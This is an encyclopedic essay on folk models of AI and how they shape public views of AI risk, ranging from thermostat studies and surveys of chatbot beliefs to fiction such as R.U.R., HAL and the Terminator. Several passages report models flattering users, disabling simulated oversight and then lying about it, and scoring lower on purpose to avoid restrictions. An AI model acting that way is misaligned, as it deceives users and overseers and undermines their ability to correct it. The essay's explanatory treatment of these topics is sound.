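# Folk models of machine minds and the public perception of AI risk

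## What folk models are and how they can mislead

A folk model is an everyday, mostly unstated idea of how something works, which people use to explain and predict it. People have folk models of illness, money, household machines and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Someone who has never studied AI may still suppose that a computer is cold and logical, that it does exactly what its programmers wrote, or that it will become dangerous once it becomes conscious. Such ideas can affect how the public judges the risks of AI, from a chatbot's bad medical advice to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Psychologists, anthropologists and communication researchers study folk models under several names, including "folk theory", "mental model", "cultural model" and "cultural mindset".

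### Two ideas of a thermostat

People's beliefs about home thermostats are a clear example of folk models. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents and found two competing theories of how the dial works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when the room reaches it. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory correct. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory, a rough figure based on a few small studies, including his own interviews with 12 people.

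The valve theory predicts how its holders use a thermostat. A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal and said that in a cold house he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air out fast, then turn it down again. Someone who thinks this way must balance incoming heat against lost heat by hand, so they should adjust the dial often. Automatic recordings from New Jersey townhouses showed this pattern in one home, where the setting changed almost hourly whenever someone was awake. In another, it changed mainly when people got up, went out, came home or ate.

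Kempton had not interviewed either household, and he conceded that disagreements over the right temperature could produce the same pattern of settings. His follow-up, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, combined interviews with thermostat records from seven Michigan houses. In one house, settings ranged from 50 to 86°F, and the woman who ran the household described turning the dial up to get the house hot and then cutting it back. Kempton presented two such cases in detail and wrote that they make a link from model to behaviour plausible but do not prove it. Behaviour alone is weaker evidence. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* tracked radiator settings in 47 flats for a year, and in about a quarter of them the residents hardly touched the controls, so their settings give little evidence of how they thought the controls worked.

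Bill called himself "ignorant" about thermostats while laying out a complete set of rules for using one, which is typical of knowledge that people have never had to put into words. His model was also hard to change. Under questioning, he worked out a feedback mechanism to explain his parents' furnace, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had soon forgotten that explanation. Physics students similarly fit their lessons on motion into the ideas they already had.

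A wrong model can still be useful. People who hold the valve theory of thermostats correctly expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, whereas one husband used the feedback theory and wrongly concluded that it saves nothing. Kempton thought a departure from engineering mattered only if it made people less comfortable or wasted their effort or energy. Folk models of AI can be judged similarly, by whether they lead people to wrong conclusions about a risk.

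### Opinions and stereotypes

An opinion poll records what people think of AI. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between 63% and 70% said they at least somewhat trust the accuracy of the information these systems generate on topics such as health, elections and the law, depending on the topic. The figures don't show why. One respondent may suppose that a chatbot copies its facts from a checked database, while another has simply found its answers good so far. Both give the same answer, but the first has no reason to expect a chatbot to invent a court case. In *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021), the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that conducted long interviews on the subject, says it aims to find out "how people think, rather than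 what they think".

A stereotype assigns a trait to a whole class, such as coldness to robots or cleverness to computers. It contains no mechanism, and it becomes part of a folk model only when people reason from it. One person may reason that machines have no feelings, so they have no motives, and therefore no reason to harm anyone. Another may start from the same belief and conclude that nothing would restrain a machine from harming people.

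### Misalignment

Much of the argument over AI risk is about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one common cause is a goal that only imperfectly represents what people wanted.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a small case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Chatbots are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version trained with an additional signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wanted helpful answers, but the ratings measured whether users liked an answer, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new version flattered users,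 validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to produce this, and that the ratings probably amplified it. The version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and trial users had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

Nobody programmed the flattery, and it can be explained without assuming that the system is hostile or has become conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive. The most extreme concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system.

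### False beliefs, bad inferences and wrong warning signs

A folk model can distort a person's view of AI by including a false belief about how AI works, leading to an inference that does not follow, or drawing attention to the wrong warning sign. Any of these can raise or lower perceived risk.

False beliefs about how chatbots work are common. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the best available answer, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next, and regular users did no better. A third thought programmers had written down rules for how the chatbot should write.

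These errors tend to reassure people. If a chatbot were a database, it would hold only what somebody put into it, and if it followed written rules, whoever wrote them could rewrite them. Neither picture allows for a chatbot that flatters users although nobody designed it to. The analysis suggests that the database belief leads to unwarranted trust, which is plausible, but its figures do not test the connection. Many chatbots now also search the web, so "looking up" is less wrong than it was, but they still compose the reply. False beliefs can also alarm people, as when someone fears an ordinary chatbot because they imagine it brooding over an insult between conversations, when it is computing nothing of the kind.

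An inference can go wrong even when it starts from a fact. Language models produce text by predicting what comes next, but they can still do harm, since a system built this way can also write computer code and operate other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about having done so.

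Other inferences can make people more afraid of AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy is the capacity to act and choose without human direction, and sentience is the capacity to have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Neither implies the other, yet participants who read that an AI was sentient also rated it as more autonomous. This effect was stronger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience. Autonomy also raised perceived threat more than sentience did, and the direct effect of sentience on perceived threat was inconsistent across the experiments. A news story about a chatbot's supposed feelings could therefore make the chatbot seem more independent than anything in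 the story warrants.

It is harder to notice when someone is watching for the wrong sign, because they may hold no false belief. Someone who expects a dangerous machine to be angry will watch for threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, and leaves open whether such outputs foreshadow anything worse. Such threats are frightening, but alone they are weak evidence of what the system could do. Less dramatic behaviour can matter more. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions. Someone watching for anger would be fully reassured by a polite system with good test results.

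### What counts as a mistake

Experts' average level of worry is a poor standard for judging whether a folk model is distorted, because experts disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Asked how far they agreed with the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, academics averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale and safety researchers averaged 1.29. Only a tenth of those invited took part, and few were safety researchers, so the exact gap is uncertain. The survey also found that 63% of participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Experts may be reasoning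 from folk models too when a question falls outside their specialty.

Averages also conceal the spread of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey cited for comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. Estimates also vary with the question. The 272 specialists consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% on average, if current practices continue. "Catastrophic" there could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. Saeri and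 colleagues caution that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. A member of the public who says 2% or 40% therefore cannot be shown to be wrong.

Technical facts about how developers train a system, what a reward signal measures, or what a model did in a documented test are a firmer standard. Facts about how a system works also stay true longer than facts about what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. A correct claim that AI cannot do something may therefore be false a year later.

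### How researchers measure folk models

Long interviews show people's reasoning most directly, because interviewees choose their own words and the interviewer can follow an assumption through to its consequences. But the samples are small. FrameWorks interviewed 25 people for about two hours each, which can reveal a shared way of thinking but not what percentage of Americans share it. Interviewees may also give the answers they think the interviewer wants. The woman whose thermostat setting changed often at first gave Kempton a tidy account of feedback and a regular daily schedule. Her valve-like reasoning emerged in a second interview, when they could discuss graphs of her own settings. Interviewees' figures of speech can also be mistaken for their beliefs. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that interviewees in the United States and India spoke of chatbots "thinking" and "reading"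 partly because they lacked other words for what the systems do.

Open-ended survey questions, such as asking people to complete "AI is like ...", give researchers less depth but more respondents. They record the image people think of before a researcher has suggested one, and researchers can repeat them to track changes. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler question of this type, asking 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. But researchers can't tell from such short answers what people infer about AI. Someone who answers "Terminator" may fear AI, be joking, or have just seen the film.

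Rating scales ask people how far they agree with statements such as that an AI can plan or can feel pain. They allow exact comparisons between groups, systems and years, but they also suggest ideas to respondents. *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, an interview study of how non-experts understand climate terms, points out that survey questions necessarily supply some information and often leave little space for a respondent's own ideas. A person who had never wondered whether software feels pain will still tick a box. Earlier questions can affect answers even about a device as familiar as a thermostat. In one survey of 43 college students, the share who would turn the dial past the desired temperature to heat a house faster ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which comparable situations the researchers had asked about beforehand.

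In survey experiments, like those of Pauketat and colleagues, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the text, which none of the other methods can establish. The experiments measure reactions to a particular description, usually minutes after people read it. Researchers need a follow-up to learn whether the same idea guides readers at home or lasts until the following week.

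### From measurement to message

One established use of these measurements is the mental models method of risk communication, developed at Carnegie Mellon University about three decades ago. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) start from the principle that a message should focus on what people need to know but don't already. They complain that communicators more often ask technical experts what to tell the public, and then blame the public when the message fails.

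In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe the procedure. Researchers first identify the science relevant to their audience's decisions and draw it as an influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show which factors affect which outcomes. They then use open-ended interviews to learn how the audience understands the same subject, and compare the two accounts to find the gaps. Finally, they write messages to address those gaps and test them, for instance by asking readers to think aloud as they read.

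Interviews in a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, showed that people thought of it as a lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump, but householders can readily fix the problem. A leaflet that described only the danger would have left that error uncorrected and perhaps made people feel more helpless. Comparing expert and public beliefs can also show experts what they have missed. Specialists promoting a disinfectant dip for poultry in Kenya had not known that shoppers avoided the treated birds because they feared the chemicals.

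Drawing the expert diagram is harder when the subject is AI. Specialists can draw much of the path from a reward signal to unintended behaviour, but they would disagree widely about how likely the later steps are, where a system escapes correction. The diagram can mark those steps as disputed. Communicators could then use it to correct the belief that AI systems give prewritten answers, without telling people how afraid to be.

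## Where the image of the cold machine came from

Bill understood his thermostat by comparing it to a gas pedal. Until recently, people trying to picture a thinking machine had no such familiar device to compare it to, but they had stories. *AI narratives*, a project of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces the typical public idea of AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence to hundreds of years of stories about humans and machines. Many of the best-known stories add the idea of intelligence without feeling. That idea is much newer than the idea of an artificial person, and several of the works that made it famous are about machines that turn out to have feelings.

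### Olimpia and Frankenstein's creature

The oldest imaginary machines were not cold. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with intelligence in their hearts. Medieval legends told of a bronze head that could answer any question. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) recounts that these tales end badly, but that their moral is about the pride of the head's makers.

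From the late seventeenth century to the early nineteenth, European craftsmen built real automata, such as Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player. Audiences watched these machines behave like people, though they had no minds. E. T. A. Hoffmann based his story *The Sandman* (1816) on that experience. A student, Nathanael, falls in love with Olimpia, whom a professor presents as his daughter. She sings and dances in perfect time, her hand is ice-cold, and she answers almost everything with "Ah, ah!" Nathanael takes this for depth of soul. His friend finds her playing unpleasantly exact, like a machine's. When Nathanael discovers that she is an automaton, he goes mad and later kills himself.

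Olimpia can hardly think, so she fits only half of the later image. But Hoffmann already saw how easily people mistake reason for coldness. When Nathanael's sensible, loving fiancée, Clara, tells him to burn a morbid poem, he calls her a lifeless automaton, yet he finds deep feeling in a doll. After the scandal, the young men of the town ask their sweethearts to sing a little out of time and to sometimes say things that show real thought and feeling.

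The artificial being in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is intelligent and dangerous, but not cold. He learns to speak by secretly watching a family, gathers firewood for them and weeps over books. He begins to kill after his maker, Victor Frankenstein, abandons him and the family drives him away. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor. He asks for a companion, and when Victor destroys the unfinished one, the creature takes revenge on the people Victor loves. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov later used the name "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that our creations will rise against us. Many later writers kept the rebellion but left out the creature's reasons for it.

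### The factory that left out feeling

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* portrayed robots as highly intelligent but without feelings. It also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The play reached English readers in 1923. Its robots are made of artificial flesh, in a factory that mixes livers and brains in vats and spins nerves by the mile.

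Harry Domin, the general manager, explains the design to a visitor, Helena Glory. Old Rossum, the inventor, wanted to copy a human being completely to prove that God was unnecessary. After ten years he had something that lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, asked which human traits a worker could do without. A person feels happy, plays the piano and goes for walks, but none of this helps with weaving or counting. Domin compares such extras to tassels on a gasoline motor. He thinks the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs, so the robots have enormous intelligence and "no soul". When Helena asks why the company doesn't give them one, the business manager, Busman, replies that it would increase the cost of production.

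To prove that his typist Sulla is a robot, Domin offers to have her cut open. Sulla, who knows four languages, doesn't object and says only that she would stop moving. Marius, the robot who would take her to the dissecting room, can't tell whether he would be sorry. Helena is horrified, and a few minutes later she mistakes the human managers for robots and offers to liberate them.

The robots are already regaining some feeling. Occasionally one throws down its work and gnashes its teeth, which the managers call a breakdown in the mechanism but Helena takes as a sign of a soul. Dr Gall, who heads the experimental department, is also developing pain nerves "for industrial reasons", because a robot that feels nothing will break its hand by putting it into a machine.

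Ten years later, at Helena's request, Gall has secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly by changing what he calls their "irritability". She had hoped that robots a little more like people would understand people and could not hate them. One of the altered robots, Radius, smashes statues, refuses to work and tells her that he wants to be master over people. When Gall pricks him with a needle and threatens him with the stamping mill, Radius's heart flutters and he sweats with fear. Radius then leads the attack on the factory. The robots kill every human being except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

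Gall believes, as this evidence suggests, that the robots were safe while they were cold and became dangerous once they could feel. Čapek gives other characters good reasons to disagree. Governments had already turned robots into soldiers, and a newspaper in the second act reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. Killing on that scale required only obedience. Busman points out that Gall altered only about one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, which customers' demand had increased until the robots were stronger than humanity. Alquist blames the pursuit of profit, and the argument is still unresolved when the robots break in.

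The victorious robots keep working. Within a year they have dug a billion tons of coal, set nine million spindles running, and run out of room for the goods. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, Radius says they had thought it was for future generations, but the robots cannot reproduce and Helena has burned the formula. The scene resembles the paperclip maximiser, a much later thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit.

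The hopeful ending also depends on feeling. When Alquist threatens to dissect a young robot, also named Helena, her companion Primus offers himself in her place, and she then offers herself in his. Alquist recognises the love that Sulla and Marius lacked in the first act and sends the couple away as a new Adam and Eve. The leader of the revolt is the robot whom Gall found trembling, but someone who knows only that the robots revolt will probably imagine cold killers.

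### Reason as a set of rules

Čapek's managers thought feeling was expensive. After the Second World War, influential American researchers came to treat it as an obstacle to reason. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein and colleagues, 2013) describes how economists, mathematicians, psychologists and military strategists redefined reason as "rationality", a finite set of exact rules that one could apply without judgment. Their "rational actors" included business firms, chess players, the mafia, computers and nuclear superpowers.

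Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, was central to this work. A game theorist lists each player's options, scores every combination by how good it is for each player, and works out the best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, wanted its solutions to supply rules of behaviour for every conceivable situation.

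Merrill Flood, a mathematician who contributed to the prisoner's dilemma, worked at RAND, a California think tank that studied nuclear strategy. In 1952 he had his three teenage children bid for a babysitting job. The lowest bid would win, but they could form coalitions so that they would all do better. After a week they had not reached an agreement, and the winning bid was 90 cents, which was grossly irrational by Flood's calculations. He compared their mistake to that of warring nations that fail to split the difference.

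This idea of reason reversed an older ranking, in which nineteenth-century writers placed mechanical calculation below real understanding. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines, concluded from them that even complex computation requires little or no intelligence, and employers gave such work to badly paid labourers. Once following rules became the model of reason, a computer could seem the ideal reasoner, and its lack of emotion an advantage. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, quotes Erickson and colleagues on the appeal of defining reason this way, which spared theorists from dealing with decision makers' personalities, histories and prejudices.

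The Cold War rationalists were not a unified school. Herbert Simon argued that real minds rely on rough shortcuts, Morgenstern wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict, and Flood came to doubt that game theory applied to much beyond parlour games. Goederle, reviewing the book, describes its subjects as a small but very influential group of white Americans. The evidence that they influenced popular culture is mostly timing and resemblance, but one connection is direct. Stanley Kubrick read the work of Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, and met him before making *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which an automatic "doomsday machine" retaliates for a nuclear attack and nobody can stop it.

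Most people knew nothing of game theory, but they did encounter computers through the large organisations that used them for bills, payrolls and student records. The punched cards often carried a warning not to fold, spindle or mutilate them. During the 1964 protests at the University of California, Berkeley, students asked the university not to fold, spindle or mutilate *them*. They objected to an institution that handled people by rule, and the computer was a convenient symbol of it. Čapek had made a similar joke four decades earlier in *R.U.R.*, where Domin tells Helena that all the company's officials are robots.

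### Colossus, HAL and the Terminator

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), apply the Cold War ideal of unemotional judgment to nuclear weapons. The United States gives control of its arsenal to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain. In the film, the president reassures the public that Colossus knows no fear, hate or envy and cannot act in a fit of temper. Colossus soon links up with a Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles. Colossus then announces that it will end war, as its builders intended, by ruling humanity. Nobody can switch it off, and because it lacks the emotions its builders thought dangerous, nobody can appeal to its feelings either.

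HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a calm and courteous voice. It reports a fault in a component that turns out to work perfectly. When the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it, HAL reads their lips, and it goes on to kill four of the five people on board. In the accompanying novel, Arthur C. Clarke explains that HAL was under orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two men, which conflicted with its design as a truthful machine. This is close to what is now called misalignment, since the harm comes from instructions whose consequences nobody had thought through. The film leaves out this explanation, so many viewers will remember HAL only for its calm voice.

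In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet has tried to exterminate humanity and sends a robot assassin back in time. A human soldier explains that the robot can't be bargained with, that it feels no "pity, or remorse, or fear", and that it will never stop. The robot's coldness means that nothing restrains it, but its goal comes from Skynet, so viewers who think it kills because it is cold are adding a motive of their own.

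This film has been used to depict AI for an unusually long time. In 2018 the Royal Society noted that many British news outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator, and it pointed to an economic reason for the repetition. Films are expensive, so studios prefer to finance ones that resemble earlier successes. Journalists working to a deadline similarly draw on a small stock of familiar images. *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026) returns to the long history of killer AI in cinema, which shows that the genre is still a reference point.

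### Spock, Data and the "Straw Vulcan"

A hero could have the same trait. Mr Spock, the science officer in *Star Trek* (1966), is half human and half Vulcan, an alien species that suppresses emotion and lives by logic. He isn't a machine, but his shipmates often compare him to one. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987) gave his role to an android, Data, who is stronger and quicker than his human colleagues but cannot feel emotions and wishes he could. Data is loyal and kind, and the series presents his lack of emotion as a loss to him. His twin Lore, an earlier model with emotions, turns out to be murderous. The two androids repeat Čapek's contrast between the contented robot and the altered one.

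A Straw Vulcan is a supposedly logical character who fails so that passion and intuition can win. The name comes from TV Tropes, a website that catalogues plot devices, and plays on "straw man", a caricature of an opponent's view that is easy to knock down. In her talk *The Straw Vulcan* (2011), Julia Galef, a podcaster and writer on rationality, argued that such characters give a false picture of what it means to be rational.

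Galef's first example is an episode in which Spock's shuttle has crashed among hostile aliens. He shows them his superior weapons and expects them to retreat, because that would be in their interest. Instead they become angry and attack. Spock calls their reaction illogical, and the ship's doctor blames his logic. Galef thinks Spock was not logical enough, because he ignored plenty of evidence that others do not behave as he does. She defines rationality as forming accurate beliefs and choosing the actions most likely to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. In fiction, being rational instead means expecting everyone else to be rational, waiting for complete information, never trusting intuition, having no emotions, and valuing only what one can count, such as money or efficiency.

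Galef accepts that anger or fear can spoil a decision. But reasoning has to serve a goal, and people have goals because they care about some outcomes more than others. She describes patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio whose brain injuries left their reasoning intact but stopped them from reacting emotionally to their thoughts. Their jobs and relationships fell apart. When Damasio offered one of them a pen or a wallet as a gift, the man took about twenty minutes to choose the wallet, then left a message asking to swap it for the pen.

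One of Galef's theories is that the caricature came from the social sciences. Economists often use money as a stand-in for whatever a person values, and the public may have concluded that a rational person values only money. Neither economists' models nor game theory requires this. In game theory, the numbers can represent anything a player cares about, including other people's happiness. Galef doubts that anyone can say whether television created the popular idea of rationality or copied it, and she suspects that each influenced the other.

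Her criticism soon entered writing about AI. Luke Muehlhauser's *Why Spock Is Not Rational*, part of a series on the prospect of superhuman machines, reused the example of the aliens. However, Galef's account of goals is about people and doesn't apply directly to machines. A chess program works towards checkmate without caring about anything, and OpenAI's chatbot learned to flatter its users through reward signals that did not depend on its having feelings. It is therefore also a mistake to conclude that a machine without feelings can have no goals.

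### What children made of computers

People may also have formed the image of the cold machine by comparing themselves with computers. *The Second Self* (1984) reports what Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found when she observed and interviewed children growing up with computers and electronic toys.

The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children decide whether something is alive largely by how it moves, and that older children count only things that move by themselves. Computer toys hardly move, so the children Turkle studied argued about the toys' psychology instead. One boy lost to Merlin, a toy that plays tic-tac-toe, and shouted that it had cheated. Other children then debated whether Merlin could cheat if it didn't know it was cheating.

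Older children often accepted that computers think, but said that people differ from machines because they have emotions. A 12-year-old predicted that when computers were as smart as people, they would do many of the jobs, while people would run the restaurants, taste the food, have families and love each other. Philosophers since Aristotle had distinguished humans from animals by their ability to reason. Turkle argued that the children were now comparing people with computers rather than animals, and so defined people by their ability to feel.

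On this account, people see machines as cold because they have reserved warmth for themselves. This idea could arise without frightening films, and it doesn't imply that machines are dangerous, since the 12-year-old's future sounds rather pleasant. But the children Turkle observed playing with Merlin also watched television and went to the cinema. Her fieldwork shows how they reasoned about machines, but it can't separate what they learned from the toys from what they had picked up from *Star Trek*.

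### Machines that do feel

Many famous machines don't fit the cold image. The most awkward exception is HAL, which people often cite as the model of a cold computer. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions, but that nobody can say whether they are real. As the surviving astronaut disconnects its memory, HAL repeatedly says that it is afraid and that it can feel its mind going. Kubrick never settles whether HAL is frightened or only producing the words. The two astronauts are so subdued that HAL can seem the most emotional character on the ship.

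In *Blade Runner* (1982), the makers of artificial humans expect them to develop emotions after a few years, so they limit their lives to four. The police identify them with a test of empathy. Roy Batty, who leads a group of these artificial humans, asks his maker for a longer life and kills him, then later saves the policeman hunting him. C-3PO, a robot in *Star Wars* (1977), worries constantly. Even the Terminator softens in the 1991 sequel, where a reprogrammed model protects a boy and says it now knows why people cry, though it can never cry itself.

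An entirely cold machine makes a good threat but a poor main character, so writers have a practical reason to give their machines feelings. The Royal Society points out that viewers identify easily with the robots of the television series *Westworld* because they are played by human actors, express human emotions and follow familiar plots of escape and self-discovery. Writers therefore often start with a cold machine and build the story around whether it will begin to feel, as Čapek did.

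Japanese fiction has different well-known robots. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968, is a friendly robot child, and Doraemon is a plump blue robot cat. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts Doraemon with the Terminator and describes machines in Japanese fiction as more often friends or tools. This contrast rests on a few prominent characters and does not establish whether public attitudes also differ.

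Fiction therefore includes both unfeeling machines and machines that become dangerous when they begin to feel. The cold machine is very prominent, especially in American films from the late 1960s to the 1980s. A viewer could learn from the Terminator that a machine without feelings will kill, or from Radius that a machine is safe until it develops them.

### How uniform the tradition is

The broadest attempt to describe these stories is the 2018 report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. It draws on four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists, policymakers and others. It covers the English-speaking West, particularly Britain, and summarises expert discussion rather than providing a systematic review.

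The participants found that stories tend to give AI a body, usually a human one. They offered three explanations. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals and so imagine other intelligent beings in their own form. People also imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need bodies to show. The bodies are often exaggeratedly male or female, like the muscular Terminator or Ava, the beautiful robot of *Ex Machina* (2014). Exceptions include the worldwide system in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* and the benevolent Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

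Stories about AI also run to extremes. In them, AI either abolishes disease and work or makes people obsolete and enslaves them. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two of the project's researchers, pair these outcomes as hopes and fears. The report explains the gloomy outcomes by noting that a perfect world makes a dull story. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal makes the same point about Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules meant to stop robots from harming people. If the laws worked perfectly, she notes, there would be no story. She also finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

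The third theme was control, or its loss, which one researcher found to recur in films about AI after analysing more than 100,000 film subtitles. The Royal Society had heard similar concerns when it brought members of the public together with scientists to discuss machine learning. Control may connect the stories better than coldness does, because it covers Hephaestus's obedient servants, Frankenstein's resentful creature and the unemotional Colossus. The report lists "inhumanity" and "alienation" among the fears, but coldness is not one of its main findings.

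The project's scholars differ in emphasis about the value of this tradition. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, says that science fiction has explored all of today's questions about AI for a very long time and in very sophisticated ways. She regards it as a large collection of thought experiments that researchers should take seriously. Beth Singler, an anthropologist, says that the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia, and that most of the stories are by and for young white men. Both can be right, because Dillon is describing the whole tradition and Singler is describing the stories that dominate it. The report similarly finds that accurate and varied stories exist, but that a small number of similar ones dominate public debate.

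The same distinction applies to the cold machine. Someone who has read Čapek, Clarke and Banks has met machines that are obedient, frightened, loving and wise, while someone who has seen only the picture of a metal skull above a newspaper article about AI safety has met one kind. In her talk, Galef warned against relying on intuition to judge the chance of an AI disaster. There are many more stories about robot apocalypses, she said, than about AI that goes in a "nice, boring, pleasant way", and storytellers choose the apocalypse for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is.

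## Why people see machines as thinking but not feeling

A 12-year-old quoted by Sherry Turkle expected computers to do the jobs and people to do the loving. Adults divide minds in a similar way when psychologists ask them about frogs, babies, God and robots. Their answers suggest that the idea of a machine that thinks but doesn't feel could have become popular without films, because it fits how people judge minds in general. This is hard to prove, since nearly everyone who answers such surveys has also seen films about such machines.

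### Thirteen characters

The best-known study of the subject is *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, by the Harvard psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). They wanted to know whether people think minds differ only in degree or in more than one way. On a website, they showed people 13 characters, each with a picture and a short description. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and a robot called Kismet.

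*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* describes Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals from sound and sight and responds with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling, so it was not an obviously cold machine.

Each survey dealt with one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, making plans or telling right from wrong. Respondents used a five-point scale to compare all 78 pairs of characters on that capacity, judging, for example, whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain. Six other surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, most of whom had found the site through links from other psychology pages. The typical respondent was a white, Christian woman, and the average age was 30,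 so the sample did not represent any country's population.

The researchers averaged the answers to score each character on each capacity, then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. Fear and hunger, for example, would be grouped together if the characters that scored high on one also scored high on the other. Principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few underlying ones, reduced the 18 capacities to two dimensions that explained 97% of the variation. The first, experience, is the capacity to feel. It explained 88% of the variation and covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, agency, is the capacity to plan and act. It explained 8% and covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and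 thought.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report that the robot Kismet scored between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on agency, but about the same as a dead woman on experience. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Recognising other people's emotions counted towards agency, so in this scheme a machine can notice that someone is sad without being able to feel sad.

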